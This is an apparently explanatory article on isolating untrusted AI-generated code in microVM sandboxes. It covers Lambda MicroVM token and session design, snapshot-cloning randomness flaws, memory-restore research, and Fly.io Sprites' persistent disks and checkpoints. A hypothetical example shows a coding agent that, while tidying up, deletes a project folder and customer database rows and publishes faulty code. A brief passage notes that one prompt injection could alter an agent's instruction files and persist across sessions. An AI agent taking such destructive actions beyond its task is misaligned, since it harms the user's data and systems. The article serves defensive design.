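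Each machine also has a fixed limit of eight hours, which includes suspended time, according to AWS's FAQ as of November 2026. The launch post calls the limit "total runtime", which leaves unclear whether suspended time counts. The machine launched at 10:00 can't last beyond 18:00, whatever policy the developer sets and even if the user is still working.

The application can copy files out when Lambda calls its termination hook. Saving each result as soon as it is ready is safer, because the untrusted code runs in the same machine as the application and may have damaged it by then.

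### Limits at launch and later changes

At launch, a machine could have up to 16 virtual processors, 32 GB of memory and 32 GB of disk. The service ran only on ARM64 processors, which use different machine code from the Intel and AMD chips in most older servers. Python code usually works on both, but packages built only for Intel and AMD chips will not run directly. The developer chooses a baseline size, and the machine can temporarily grow to four times that size. AWS charges for the baseline while the machine runs and for anything above it only when the machine uses it.

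The service began in five regions: Northern Virginia, Ohio, Oregon, Ireland and Tokyo. On 19 August AWS (2026) added Mumbai, Singapore, Sydney, Frankfurt and Stockholm. On 25 August AWS (2026) added private connections, which let a bank or hospital, for example, manage and reach its machines from its own AWS network without sending the traffic over the public internet. These connections do not change the isolation between microVMs.

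### What the developer still has to get right

AWS manages the physical servers and Firecracker, restores the machines, routes the traffic and checks the tokens. The developer has to keep track of which user should have which machine. Cui calls this "the real engineering work" because Lambda functions do not require it.

The developer needs a record that links each user to one machine. When a request arrives, the developer's server should identify the user from their login, look up that user's machine, and request a token for it. If the user has no live machine, the server launches one and stores its identifier. If the server instead accepted a machine identifier from the browser, a user might be able to ask for somebody else's machine, and Lambda would accept the token because the developer's own server had requested it.

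The permission to create tokens needs protection too. The example operator policy in AWS's *Security and permissions* allows token creation for machines from every image in the account. A program with that permission could access any user's machine, so the developer should keep the permission on their server and out of the browser and the sandbox.

#### Short-lived tokens

Anyone who obtains a token can use it until it expires. AWS's *Best practices for Lambda MicroVMs* recommends tokens that last 15 to 30 minutes and allow access only to the ports the application needs. Several of AWS's code examples allow all ports, which is convenient for testing but exposes any other server the untrusted code starts. Direct command-line access requires a separate kind of token and works only if the developer enabled it when launching the machine.

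Suspending the machine does not cancel a token. Classmethod found that the same token worked before and after a pause. A legitimate user therefore doesn't need a new one, but someone who has stolen a token can also use it to wake the machine.

#### A narrow execution role

An execution role is a set of permissions that lets a machine use other AWS services. The developer should assume that untrusted code can do everything the role allows. If the assistant keeps all its users' spreadsheets in one storage area and the role can read the whole area, a program in one user's machine could download another user's sales figures with a permitted request, and neither Firecracker nor KVM would stop it.

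The role is optional. Without one, the machine cannot use other AWS services, but Lambda also doesn't send the machine's logs to AWS's logging service. A role that can only write logs is a reasonable compromise. The developer can provide the spreadsheet by including a temporary link to that one file in the launch text.

On its product page, AWS also recommends running generated code in a different environment from the agent that wrote it, because the agent's memory may contain credentials. In the spreadsheet example, the program that calls the model stays outside the microVM and sends in only the Python code and the data that code needs.

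#### Deletion at the end

The developer should terminate each machine when its session ends, with the time limits as a backup in case the termination request fails. Suspending the machine instead stops the compute charge but preserves the user's data. Even after termination, the developer has to separately delete any spreadsheets or results that the application has copied to other storage, and any customer names that a program has printed to the logs.

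### Giving a used machine to a second user

Suppose the developer reuses machines after their sessions end to spare new users the ten-second launch. Ana analyses her sales figures and leaves. The developer's server then gives Ben the same machine's address and a new token. Lambda allows this because a machine can accept several connections and the service cannot distinguish Ana from Ben.

A program the model writes for Ben can list the files on the machine and find Ana's spreadsheet. The table she loaded may still be in the memory of a running Python process. If Ana is malicious, she could leave a background program running to copy whatever Ben uploads. Her old token may also still work, so she could return to the machine while Ben is using it.

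Ana and Ben are both inside the same machine, so the isolation around it does not separate them from each other. This is true even if nobody escapes and the guest kernel, KVM and Firecracker all work perfectly. Suspending the machine between Ana's use and Ben's would not help, because AWS designed suspension to keep files and running programs intact.

Deleting Ana's files before Ben arrives is also unreliable, because her code may have changed the operating system, including the tools the developer would use to clean up. The developer should terminate her machine and launch a fresh one from the image for Ben. If launches are too slow, a pool of pre-launched machines is safe as long as no user has used any of them.

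Ordinary Lambda functions have the same problem because they reuse their microVMs for successive requests. AWS now sells a tenant isolation mode for them. According to its pricing page, Lambda never uses one tenant's environment for another tenant's request in this mode. With Lambda MicroVMs, the developer has to enforce that rule.

### What "no shared resources" leaves out

AWS promises "no shared kernel and no shared resources between users" in its launch post. The kernel claim is true of the guest kernel if each user has a separate machine.

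Two users' machines may still run on the same physical server, because Amazon designed Lambda to mix unrelated customers on its hardware. They would then share processors, memory chips, network hardware and the host kernel, so one machine could slow the other down or infer its data through a side channel.

AWS's FAQ is worded more carefully. It states that no two environments share a kernel or "memory space", but does not promise this for the rest of the hardware. It also describes Firecracker as "hardware-level isolation", which means that the processor enforces the boundary between the virtual machines, not that each user gets a separate processor.

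Developers can run containers inside a microVM. Code that escapes from one of these containers enters the guest, and a further flaw in Firecracker or KVM could let it reach the host. InfoQ therefore also overstates the isolation when it says that a container escape in one session cannot reach another session or the host.

Besides hardware, users of one application share a memory quota. AWS limits the total memory of all running and suspended machines in a developer's account in each region. A user who can open unlimited sessions could exhaust this quota and prevent everyone else from starting a machine. Suspending idle machines does not free any of the quota, so the developer should limit the number of machines per user and terminate the ones nobody needs.

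The users' machines also start from the same image. Environment variables are part of that image, so a password stored in one is present in every user's machine, where untrusted code may be able to read it. AWS tells developers to create secrets in the launch hook, after each machine has started, rather than while building the image.

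## How one snapshot starts many machines, and what is copied with it

Every user's machine starts as a copy of one snapshot. The Amazon engineer Marc Brooker calls these copies clones in *Lambda Snapstart, and snapshots as a tool for system builders* (2022). With cloning, users don't have to wait for Python to start and load its libraries. But cloning also duplicates random numbers, identifiers and passwords that should belong to one machine only, so a password stored in the image reaches every user's machine.

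### From saved files to a running machine

Firecracker saves a machine in several files. The largest holds the guest's memory. A smaller one holds the state of the virtual devices and processors, including each processor's place in the program it was running. The virtual disks are separate files, and Firecracker needs copies of them that match the saved memory.

According to AWS's *Working with snapshots*, a Lambda MicroVM snapshot includes every running process (including background programs and scheduled jobs), every file written during the build, and all open files and network connections. A network connection is only partly copied, because the snapshot contains the guest's record of it but not the server's. The server may have closed the connection, and two clones cannot both continue it.

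Restoring a machine takes five steps:

1. Firecracker recreates the virtual devices and loads the saved processor state.
2. It maps the memory file, which means that the host kernel treats the file as the guest's memory without reading it yet.
3. The virtual processors start and continue from the instruction where they stopped.
4. When the guest touches a page (a block of memory, usually 4 KB) that is not yet loaded, the processor interrupts it. The host kernel reads that page from the file, and the guest carries on. This interruption is a page fault.
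5. When the guest changes a page, the kernel first makes a private copy for that machine. The file stays as it was, so other machines can start from it.

An operator can also have a separate program on the host supply the missing pages, according to Firecracker's *Handling snapshot memory loading*. Such a program can fetch pages from another server.

### Why a fast restore can precede a slow answer

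Brooker puts the fastest Firecracker restore at 4 ms, and a restore of a reasonably sized full Linux system at about 10 ms. An older version of Firecracker's *snapshot support* document sets a target of under 8 ms on Intel processors and under 3 ms on ARM for a machine with 512 MB of memory. Firecracker can restore a machine this quickly because it reads almost none of the guest's memory during the restore.

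After a restore, the guest still has to wait for memory pages to be read when it first uses them. In *AQUIFER*, Hu, Li and Yang (2026) examined snapshots of nine small cloud functions, each with 1.5 GiB of memory, or 393,216 pages. On average, the functions used about 5.5% of those pages, or roughly 21,600, while handling requests. If each page took 50 microseconds to arrive and the guest had to wait for every one in turn, loading them would take more than a second, even though the restore itself would take a few milliseconds.

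Most remedies load the necessary pages before the guest needs them. One system, REAP, records which pages a function uses on its first run and fetches them together on later restores. *FaaSnap* (Ao, Porter and Voelker, 2022) improved on REAP with a more compact list of pages and a better layout on disk. Functions ran up to 3.5 times as fast with FaaSnap as with REAP, and on average 3.5% slower than with a snapshot already in memory.

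Lambda MicroVMs has a similar feature. While building an image, Lambda can send the application a test request, record which parts of the snapshot the application uses to answer it, and load those parts early in future launches. AWS presents this request mainly as a way to check that the image works. The spreadsheet assistant's test should load a sample spreadsheet and run a typical calculation, because a test that only returned "OK" would miss most of the benefit.

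A large service also has to get the snapshot to the right server, which Brooker calls the hardest part of building SnapStart, Lambda's snapshot feature for ordinary functions. Saving the machine in layers can reduce the traffic. The service takes one snapshot after Linux boots. It then restores that snapshot, starts a language runtime such as Python and saves only the changes, and repeats the process with the customer's code. A server that already has the Linux and Python layers needs to download only the customer's layer. Brooker says this can cut data movement by as much as 90% for common workloads.

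### Two machines, one session token

Computers usually produce random numbers with a generator, a program that keeps a hidden state and calculates each new number from it. Two generators with the same state produce the same numbers.

Suppose a toy random number generator multiplies its state by 5, adds 3, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 16. The spreadsheet application starts it during the image build, and its state is 7 when Lambda takes the snapshot. Ana's machine starts from that snapshot and creates a session token, a random string that identifies her to the application, from the next three numbers: 6, 1, 8. Ben's machine starts from the same snapshot an hour later. Its state is also 7, so it issues the same token, 618. Real generators have far larger states and better rules, but copying the state has the same effect.

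The damage depends on where the application uses the token. If the application stores everyone's conversation history in one database outside the microVMs and looks up records by token, Ben's history may overwrite Ana's, or Ana's token may give her access to his. A malicious user could also exploit this deliberately, because code in her own machine may be able to read the generator's state and work out what other clones will produce. Lambda's own access tokens are unaffected because Lambda creates them outside the machines.

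Brooker and colleagues (2021), in *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots*, show how the same problem affects other software. Programs use random identifiers as database keys and to match log entries to requests. Protocols that let several servers agree on a result assume that each server has a unique identity. Encryption keys are the most serious case, because an attacker who can predict the data used to generate a key can break the encryption. Chalios (2024), in *#snapsafety*, also describes duplicate network addresses, which can put two machines with the same identity on one network.

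A secret saved in a snapshot can cause harm even if no program generates another random number. If the application logs in to a database before the snapshot is taken, the password may remain in the memory of every clone.

### Repairing the copies

#### Fresh randomness for the guest kernel

Most programs that need secure random numbers get them from the kernel's generator, directly or through a library. That generator mixes in timing data and, where available, output from a random-number circuit in the processor. Firecracker's *Entropy for Clones* concludes that clones will not get identical numbers from the kernel, but that it is unclear whether these inputs make the numbers different enough for security. It therefore recommends supplying fresh random data after each restore.

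Writing new data to the generator's device file may not be enough, because Linux adds it to an input pool and may keep using the old state for a while. On older kernels, a program with administrator rights has to add the data and then trigger a reseed, which replaces the generator's state, before the customer's code continues. Firecracker can also give the guest a virtual random-number device, but the operator does not control when the guest reads from it.

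#### The generation identifier

Newer Linux kernels can do this automatically through the virtual machine generation identifier, or VMGenID. UAPI Group's *UAPI.14 VMGenID* defines it as a random 128-bit value that changes whenever someone clones a virtual machine or restores it to an earlier state. On each restore, Firecracker writes a new value into the guest's memory and notifies the guest, and Linux reseeds its generator when it handles the notification. Linux added support in version 5.18 for machines that use ACPI, a standard way of describing hardware to the operating system, and in 6.10 for machines that use the alternative common on ARM.

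The virtual processors may start running before Linux handles the notification. If the application creates Ben's token in that short interval, it may still use the old state. Since version 6.8, Linux has sent programs an event after reseeding, so a program can wait for it. Forcing a reseed before the customer's code runs prevents this problem on any version.

Many programs have their own random number generator, which they seed once from the kernel. Reseeding the kernel leaves these generators unchanged, and according to Firecracker, there is no general fix. A language runtime such as Java's can listen for the Linux event. Many programs use libraries such as OpenSSL for encryption, but Chalios points out that these libraries have no loop to check for the event. AWS supplies a patched OpenSSL for Lambda MicroVMs. The developer of the spreadsheet assistant has to use that version or generate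 tokens directly from the kernel's generator.

#### The application's launch hook

Developers can use the launch hook to replace what the application itself has saved. The hook can generate a new machine identifier, reseed the application's random number generators and reopen database connections. Lambda holds back outside requests until the hook succeeds, so no user should receive a token created before these changes.

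Holding back requests does not stop programs already running in the machine. A scheduled job captured in the snapshot could write to a database under the old identifier before the hook replaces it. The hook can also repair only what the developer knows about, and a library may have generated an identifier without the developer noticing. Reopening secure connections also takes time, which reduces the time saved by cloning.

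#### Secrets that arrive after the restore

Creating secrets in the launch hook, as AWS advises, is safer because the snapshot never contains them. Each clone then holds only its own user's secret, and an attacker who reads the shared image finds no secrets.

This protects the image but not the running machine, where untrusted code may still be able to read the secret. If Lambda later suspends the machine, it will also save the secret with the rest of the memory, unless the application removes the secret first.

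### Why the kernel cannot replace an existing token

If the application had created the token 618 before the snapshot and stored it in a Python variable, every clone would start with that token. Even a perfect reseed would change only the numbers generated afterwards.

The guest kernel records which pages of memory belong to the Python process, but not which bytes in them are a token. Even if the kernel could find the token, changing it might break the application, because the database or the user's browser could still have the old value. Only the application has the information needed to issue a new token and update every place that uses the old one.

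Chalios gives the example of a TLS connection, the kind that encrypts web traffic. A machine resumes, the kernel correctly reseeds its random-number generator, and the application creates a session key from good random numbers. If the operator then takes a snapshot while the connection is open, every clone receives that key, so the system is unsafe even though the generator worked as intended.

Chalios calls VMGenID a "post-mortem" mechanism because it reports a restore only after it has happened, when the machine may already be sending out sensitive data. He proposes putting the system into a quiet state before the snapshot, with no encrypted connections open, and resuming normal work only after every component has handled the restore. In early 2024 this was a prototype for systemd, the program that starts and manages services on many Linux systems. This is harder than adding a device to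 Firecracker because every service that holds unique state has to take part.

### Resuming one session once

Suspending Ana's machine when she goes to lunch and resuming it when she returns uses much of the same software as starting several machines from one snapshot, but it doesn't create a second copy. Her random number generator continues from its saved state, and no other machine produces the same numbers. Her token should stay the same, because a new one would log her out.

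AWS gives the two events separate hooks for this reason. Developers can use the launch hook to reset unique values, and the resume hook to renew expired credentials and reopen connections that closed during the pause. According to AWS's *MicrovmHooks*, a developer can give the resume hook at most 60 seconds.

Resuming is safe only if the service never uses the same suspended state twice. If a server failed ten minutes after Ana returned and the service restored her lunchtime snapshot again, the machine could repeat random numbers it had already used in those ten minutes. Some encryption methods become insecure if a program uses the same one-time number twice with the same key. Starting two machines from her snapshot so she could try two analyses side by side would also recreate the original problem, with her private data in both.

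The generation identifier changes after a restore whether or not another machine was started from the same snapshot. The application therefore can't use it to tell the two cases apart, and needs separate instructions about what to keep. Reseeding the kernel's random number generator is harmless in both cases, but automatically replacing every session token is not.

### Aquifer and snapshots in pooled memory

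Hu and colleagues built Aquifer to reduce the wait for pages when a snapshot is not on the server that needs it. Aquifer also uses memory that would otherwise go unused. Microsoft found that 25–35% of the memory in its Azure clusters was unusable because the processors in the same servers were fully allocated.

Aquifer stores snapshots in two shared pools. The faster one uses CXL, a connection that lets a processor read an external memory device much as it reads its own memory. CXL reaches only a small group of servers, so the larger pool uses RDMA, which lets a network card read another server's memory without involving that server's processor.

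#### Sorting and loading the pages

To prepare a snapshot, Aquifer replays past requests and records which pages the function touches. It then discards pages that contain only zeros, which made up 82.8% of the average snapshot. It puts the pages the function touched in the CXL pool and the rest in the RDMA pool. Hu and colleagues estimate that discarding the zero-filled pages would shrink snapshots for about 20,800 applications from 30 TiB to 5.3 TiB.

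When a request arrives, Aquifer takes a prepared Firecracker process and copies all the frequently used pages into it before the guest resumes. It fetches other pages only when the guest accesses them. Aquifer copies the frequently used pages instead of mapping them directly from the shared pool because the functions wrote to 99.1% of them, so nearly every one would have needed a private copy anyway. These pages were also scattered in about 4,200 short runs per snapshot, too many to map efficiently.

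#### Results on emulated hardware

The nine test functions included web-page rendering, video conversion, matrix multiplication and image recognition. Hu and colleagues restored up to 32 machines at once and measured the time until each function finished. Their main baseline was Firecracker fetching every missing page over RDMA. They also adapted REAP and FaaSnap to load pages from the same pool.

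On average, Aquifer was 2.2 times as fast as the Firecracker baseline, 1.3 times as fast as FaaSnap and 1.1 times as fast as REAP. It was slower than REAP on video conversion, which fills and frees many pages that Aquifer had discarded as zeros. The adapted version of FaaSnap lacked the original's local disk layout, so its weaker result does not contradict FaaSnap's original tests.

In the web-page test, the guest started sooner without advance loading, but installing pages while the function ran took 187 times as long as with Aquifer. Moving the frequently used pages to CXL memory without loading them early did not avoid this delay. Much of the improvement therefore comes from loading pages early rather than from the faster hardware.

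The gain over REAP is modest for a system that requires special memory devices, and Hu and colleagues had to emulate those devices with memory attached to another processor in the same server. The advantage could also shrink for model-written code, because the recorded list would miss more of the pages each program needs. A web-page function uses similar memory pages on every request, but one user's program may load a small table while the next draws charts with a different library.

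### Tide and agents that wait

A virtual machine that uses little memory when it is restored can use more as it runs. *Tide* (Wu, Liao and Gu, 2026) studies agents that run inside a microVM together with their harness, the program that prepares the model's input, calls the model and runs the tools it chooses. The model runs elsewhere. The harness is almost idle while it waits for the model's answer, but its memory stays on the host. A tool may then need a large amount of memory for a few seconds, and the host often keeps that memory allocated after the tool has finished.

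The host cannot easily tell these two kinds of idle memory apart. It must save the harness's pages before taking the memory back, because the harness will need them again, but writing a finished tool's useless pages to disk wastes time. The two are often mixed in the same 2 MB block, so the host may have to split the block, which slows access to whatever remains. Shrinking the guest's total memory during the wait is risky because nobody knows how much the next tool will need.

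#### A separate region for each task

Tide places the harness and each tool in separate regions of guest memory, which Wu and colleagues call arenas. Each arena consists of whole 2 MB blocks, so the host can take back one arena without disturbing the others.

A small program called Anchor, which runs in the guest outside these regions, passes on the harness's model requests and starts its tools. If the harness waits for the model longer than a grace period, Anchor pauses it and has the host move its region to disk. When the model finishes reasoning, Anchor requests the memory back before the harness resumes. When a tool exits, Anchor saves its output and has the host discard its region. The guest's memory limit stays the same throughout, so the next tool can use as much as before.

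#### Replays of recorded agents

Wu and colleagues replayed recorded runs of six tasks on the OpenCode, OpenClaude and Codex harnesses. The tasks came from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents, and included scheduling, recovering a log and merging tables. The baselines were Firecracker with a feature that lets the guest report free pages to the host, and HyperAlloc, a system running on QEMU that takes back memory the guest has freed.

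The measurement multiplied memory by the time the host had to hold it, so 1 GB held for ten seconds counted the same as 2 GB held for five.

| Harness | Memory against Firecracker | Memory against HyperAlloc | Time against Firecracker | Time against HyperAlloc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 45.3% less | 46.8% less | 5.1% longer | 2.7% longer |
| OpenClaude | 41.0% less | 39.3% less | 1.1% longer | 1.5% shorter |
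| Codex | 34.2% less | 32.9% less | 1.9% longer | 0.2% shorter |

These percentages exclude the memory each machine already held when the replay began, so the saving on the whole machine is smaller. A server that could hold 100 agents would not necessarily hold 180 after a 45% reduction. The figures also come from one recorded run of each task on each harness, so they don't measure what would happen if hundreds of agents had to read their memory back from disk at once.

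The tools in these tasks used little memory, so most of the saving came from moving the idle harness to disk. A service that follows AWS's advice and runs the agent outside the sandbox would not get that saving, because its sandbox would contain no harness. For the spreadsheet assistant, Tide could still discard the memory of each finished Python program, which might matter if users analyse large files. The Terminal-Bench results do not measure that case.

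Tide also adds some risk. The guest gets another virtual device through which it can send requests to the VMM, and the device's code has to handle malformed requests safely. The harness's memory, possibly including its credentials, is also stored on the host's disk, which the operator has to protect and clear.

### Saving memory by sharing pages

If a server ran 100 clones of a 1.5 GiB machine, giving each one a full copy of the snapshot would take 150 GiB. If each clone loaded only about 84 MiB of saved data, the average for Hu and colleagues' functions, all 100 would take about 8 GiB, plus any new working memory their programs need.

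Very little of that saving comes from sharing pages that the running machines use. Only 0.05% of the snapshot's pages were used but never changed, which is less than 1 MiB per machine. Keeping one copy of those pages instead of 100 would save about 76 MiB, or less than 1% of the 8 GiB. One likely reason is that Python stores a usage counter inside most objects, so even reading an object can change its page. An image with a large table that programs read in place might benefit more. For functions like these, sharing mainly saves storage and network traffic, because the server needs only one copy of the snapshot.

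The risk depends on how the host decides which pages to share. Linux can scan memory for identical pages and merge them, even if they came from different tenants and contain private data. A snapshot system can instead share pages that came from the same saved layer, which also avoids the processor time for scanning. Brooker prefers the second approach. It misses pages that become identical later, but these are uncommon. Everyone who shares a page already received its contents from the image.

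Sharing by origin still requires an image without secrets, and a program may be able to tell from timing whether a neighbour has used a shared page. Layers can limit who shares what. Brooker explains that the service can encrypt common layers, such as Linux, with its own key, and encrypt the layer holding each customer's code and data with that customer's key. Different customers can then share the Linux layer.

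A shared pool such as Aquifer's extends the problem from one server to many. Every connected server can reach the CXL pool, and Hu and colleagues assume that the host software on all of them is trustworthy. Aquifer relies on its own software to keep servers that restore machines from writing to the snapshots. An attacker who escaped from one microVM and took control of its host might be able to read other customers' snapshots in the pool, or alter one that other servers would later start from. An operator could reduce this danger by giving customers separate pools, which would leave more memory unused, or by encrypting their snapshots, which would add decryption time to each restore.

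## How Fly.io Sprites keep a user's disk between sessions

In January 2026 the hosting company Fly.io introduced Sprites, virtual machines for coding agents without the eight-hour limit of Lambda MicroVMs. A Sprite stops when nobody is using it, but its disk remains until the user destroys the machine. Fly.io built Sprites on Firecracker, according to Techzine's *Fly.io puts AI agents in VMs, not containers*.

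Each Sprite has eight virtual processors and 100 GB of storage, and the user has administrator rights. Three coding agents come preinstalled: Anthropic's Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex. Fly.io says creating a Sprite takes one or two seconds. All Sprites start from the same image, so the company can keep pools of empty ones ready.

### The argument for keeping the disk

Kurt Mackey, Fly.io's chief executive, argues in *Code And Let Live* (2026) that disposable sandboxes waste an agent's work, because everything the agent installed disappears when the sandbox ends and has to be downloaded again for the next task. His main example is node_modules, the folder that holds a JavaScript project's libraries. Developers also set up databases and file stores outside the sandbox because the agent can't rely on its files persisting. On a machine that persists, the agent can keep its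 finished application running, read the error logs and fix what fails.

Mackey gives examples but doesn't measure the time saved, and he admits he is selling something. By his own estimate, 99% of agent runs in sandboxes probably need less than 15 minutes, so the time limits he complains about affect few tasks.

A disposable machine has the advantage of starting from a known state, so earlier problems can't affect new work. Deno's *Security* describes a competing sandbox in which every virtual machine is temporary. A program that builds correctly on a fresh machine also can't depend on a change that somebody made by hand and forgot.

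Even without a persistent disk, developers can avoid much of the rebuilding. They can install the usual packages once in an image, as with Lambda MicroVMs, and keep the code in Git, a system that records every version of a project. Then only the packages an agent adds while working need reinstalling. TanStack's *Portable Sandbox Snapshots* describes a compromise that saves the project's files and the conversation, then restores them into a new sandbox.

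Mackey accepts that machines without lasting state are simpler, easier to run in large numbers and less damaging when they fail. A disposable machine suits a spreadsheet assistant, because the user can upload the file again. A persistent disk is more useful to a developer who keeps returning to the same project for weeks.

### Where the disk is while the machine is stopped

Fly.io's older product, Fly Machines, keeps a machine's disk on a drive in the physical server. Thomas Ptacek of Fly.io describes two drawbacks in *The Design & Implementation of Sprites* (2026). If the server fails, the customer may be left with only the last backup. Moving the machine to another server also means moving its disk, which Fly.io took three years to get right.

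Fly.io keeps the permanent copy of a Sprite's disk in object storage, a network service that stores pieces of data under names. The storage software divides the disk into chunks and never changes a chunk after writing it. A small database, the block map, records which chunks make up the current disk. Another Fly.io program, Litestream, continuously copies that database to object storage. The server's drive holds only cached chunks, which make repeated reads faster.

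A Sprite that restarts on another server therefore needs only its block map to find its disk. Johnson's *Litestream Writable VFS* puts the map's size in the low tens of megabytes at worst. Over a 10 Gb/s connection, a 10 MB map would take about 8 ms to copy, while a full 100 GB disk would take 80 seconds. The Sprite can start before the whole map arrives, because the software can look up entries directly in object storage while it copies the rest. The software then fetches chunks as programs read them, so programs may run more slowly until the new server's cache fills.

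New writes reach object storage after a short delay. Litestream collects changes to the block map and sends them about once a second. Johnson describes all Sprite storage as having "eventual durability". If the server failed, the user could lose the last moments of work, including a file that a program had treated as saved, so the claim in Fly.io's *Lifecycle and Persistence* that the durable copy is "always current" is slightly too strong.

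### What happens to memory and running programs

A Sprite pauses after about 30 seconds without activity. Fly.io first freezes its memory, a state called "warm", and the next request wakes the machine in 100 to 500 ms with its programs where they stopped. If the Sprite stays idle long enough, it becomes "cold". Fly.io discards the memory, and the next start takes one or two seconds, with the same disk but new processes.

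Users cannot choose between these states or see when a Sprite switches from one to the other. According to what appears to be a staff reply in the Fly.io forum thread *How is sprite memory snapshotted and restored?*, the company keeps memory snapshots as long as it can, but drops them when it upgrades a Sprite, or after weeks of disuse if it needs the space.

Network connections close during both warm pauses and cold stops, so an agent that was receiving a model's answer has to reconnect. To prevent a pause, a program can register a task, which keeps the Sprite running for up to an hour, and renew it as needed. Users can also register a program as a service, which Fly.io restarts after a cold stop. The service starts from the beginning, so it must save anything it needs to disk.

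### How checkpoints work

A checkpoint records the disk's state at one moment. Because chunks never change, Fly.io can make one by saving the current block map. If a file consists of chunks A and B when the user takes a checkpoint, and an agent then rewrites the second half, the software writes a new chunk C and changes the current map to A and C. The checkpoint's map still lists A and B, so restoring it makes those two chunks current again without copying them. The user pays to store three chunks instead of two.

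According to Fly.io's *Checkpoints* page, a checkpoint saves everything the user has added to the base image, including packages, settings and databases on the disk, but not memory or running programs. *Checkpoints API* says creating one takes milliseconds, without interruption. *Sprites Documentation (Full Content)* (May 2026) instead says it takes 10 to 30 seconds and that programs stop during that time. The shorter time fits the design better, so the May text is probably out of date on this point.

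The restore Mackey demonstrated took about one second. A restore ends all open sessions and restarts the user's environment, which is a container inside the virtual machine. Fly.io can restart this container without rebooting the whole virtual machine.

### Restoring a damaged project

Suppose Ana has an agent build a sales dashboard in a Sprite. By 10:10 the agent has installed the packages and set up a small database on the disk, and Ana takes a checkpoint. At 10:20 the agent saves a sales report in a folder outside the project. At 10:30 it tries to tidy up and deletes the project's source folder. It also deletes rows from the company's customer database on another server, publishes a faulty version of the code on GitHub, and announces on Slack that the dashboard is ready. Ana restores the checkpoint at 10:40.

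| Item | After the restore |
|---|---|
| Packages, source folder and local database | Back as they were at 10:10 |
| Sales report from 10:20 | Gone from the current disk |
| Web server registered as a service before 10:10 | Starts again |
| Agent's session and programs started by hand | Ended |
| Rows in the company's customer database | Still deleted |
| Code on GitHub and message on Slack | Still there |

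Ana can keep the sales report if she takes a second checkpoint just before restoring the first, as Fly.io's command reference recommends. The last five checkpoints appear as read-only folders inside the Sprite, so she can copy the report from the second one after the restore. The second checkpoint would not save any code the agent added to the source folder after 10:10, because the agent had already deleted that folder. She can protect such code by regularly saving it in Git on another server.

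The outside services need separate repairs, such as restoring a database from a backup or pushing a corrected version to GitHub. Replit, which offers a similar rollback feature, warns users that a rollback does not automatically restore their production database.

The restored disk also has no record of anything the agent did after 10:10. If Ana tells the agent to carry on, it may post the Slack message again. Repeating a payment or a customer email could do more harm, so she should check what already happened before the agent resumes.

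### What a bad session leaves behind

A Sprite's persistent disk keeps an attacker's changes along with the user's. A malicious package in a disposable machine can do harm there only until the session ends, but in a Sprite it remains in later sessions and could register itself as a service that restarts after every cold stop. An attacker could also replace a common tool with an altered version or change the instruction files that a coding agent reads when it starts, so one successful prompt injection could influence every later session.

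Credentials left on the disk make this worse. Willison found that Claude Code signs in to the user's existing Anthropic account on its first run. Ptacek adds that Claude runs commands without asking for permission. Cloudflare's *Sandbox security* tells developers to assume that untrusted code will use every file and credential it can reach. On a persistent machine, these include any left by earlier sessions.

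Fly.io's storage software runs in the same virtual machine as the user's container. Code that escaped the container could reach this software, and perhaps the Sprite's checkpoints, without breaking Firecracker's isolation. Ptacek does not explain how Fly.io restricts the software's access to object storage, so it is unclear whether such an attack could affect data beyond that Sprite.

#### Checkpoints before risky work

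Restoring a checkpoint removes a malicious package only if the user took the checkpoint before the package was installed. If Ana's agent installed the package on Monday and she notices on Friday, the checkpoints taken in between also contain it. Restoring Sunday's checkpoint would undo the week's work, and she would have to review her code before bringing it back from Git.

The newest checkpoint may not be clean, because Fly.io lets programs inside a Sprite create and restore checkpoints. This helps an agent recover from its own mistakes, but malicious code can do the same.

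#### Rebuilding from a clean image

Regularly rebuilding a Sprite can remove a malicious program even if nobody has noticed it. Ana destroys the Sprite, creates a new one, and brings back only reviewed code and a checked list of packages. If she copied the whole home folder, she might bring back the malicious program too.

Fly.io suggests replacing Sprites created with Ubuntu 25.04 because they need an upgrade to continue receiving security updates, and the easiest way to upgrade is to start again with a new machine. Rebuilding once a month would keep most hidden changes from lasting longer than a month, but it would require some of the repeated work that Mackey wants to avoid.

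#### Credentials outside the machine

Fly.io's *Connectors* store a credential outside the Sprite and add it to permitted requests, so a malicious package can misuse the access but cannot copy the credential. Checkpoints do not contain it either. Connectors protect only credentials for services the user has connected through them, and a password pasted into a settings file remains on the disk.

### What deletion has to cover

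Deleting a file from a Sprite does not delete it from existing checkpoints. If Ana uploads a customer list, takes a checkpoint and then deletes the list, programs in the Sprite can still read it while that checkpoint is among the five most recent. To remove the list, she has to delete every checkpoint that contains it. Fly.io does not let users delete the checkpoint they are on, so she may have to restore another one first.

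Fly.io also makes checkpoints automatically and hides them from the normal list. It removes older ones over time but publishes no schedule. Ana therefore also needs to look for the automatic checkpoints, or destroy the whole Sprite.

Fly.io documents the effect of destroying a Sprite for only some of the places where data may remain.

| Where data may remain | What Fly.io promises |
|---|---|
| Disk | Destroying the Sprite permanently deletes its files and packages |
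| Checkpoints | Destroying the Sprite permanently deletes them |
| Cached chunks on the server's drive | Nothing documented |
| Memory snapshots | Nothing documented |
| Backups | No duty to make any, and nothing documented about deleting those it does make |
| Credentials in a connector | Deleting the connector destroys them, as a separate step |

Cached chunks matter for privacy because they contain the same customer data as the permanent copies in object storage, though recovery does not depend on them. Memory snapshots may hold passwords that no program ever wrote to the disk, and the forum reply suggests that Fly.io can keep the snapshots for weeks while a Sprite is idle. Fly.io may delete all of this data when a user destroys the machine, even though it does not promise to. A company with a legal duty to erase personal data would still need a written answer from Fly.io on all three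 undocumented points.

ConductAtlas' *Fly.io not obligated to back up Customer Data* (2026) quotes Fly.io's terms of service, which make customers responsible for their own backups. Checkpoints can't serve as backups because they disappear with the Sprite. Ana needs to keep a copy of important work somewhere else. If she later has to erase the customer list, she must delete it from that copy too.

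## Five sandbox products measured on one host

Most of the evidence so far comes from companies that build or sell sandboxes. In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) installed five products on one physical server and tested each in the same way to get comparable figures. The paper is a preprint, but they published the test programs, so others can repeat the measurements.

Three of the products run code in microVMs. E2B uses Firecracker, Arrakis uses Cloud Hypervisor, and microsandbox uses libkrun, a VMM packaged as a library that other programs can embed. The other two are gVisor and Daytona. Daytona runs code in containers created with runc, which Docker also uses. Andronchik and Lokhmakov call the component that isolates the code the "engine", so Firecracker is an engine and E2B is a product.

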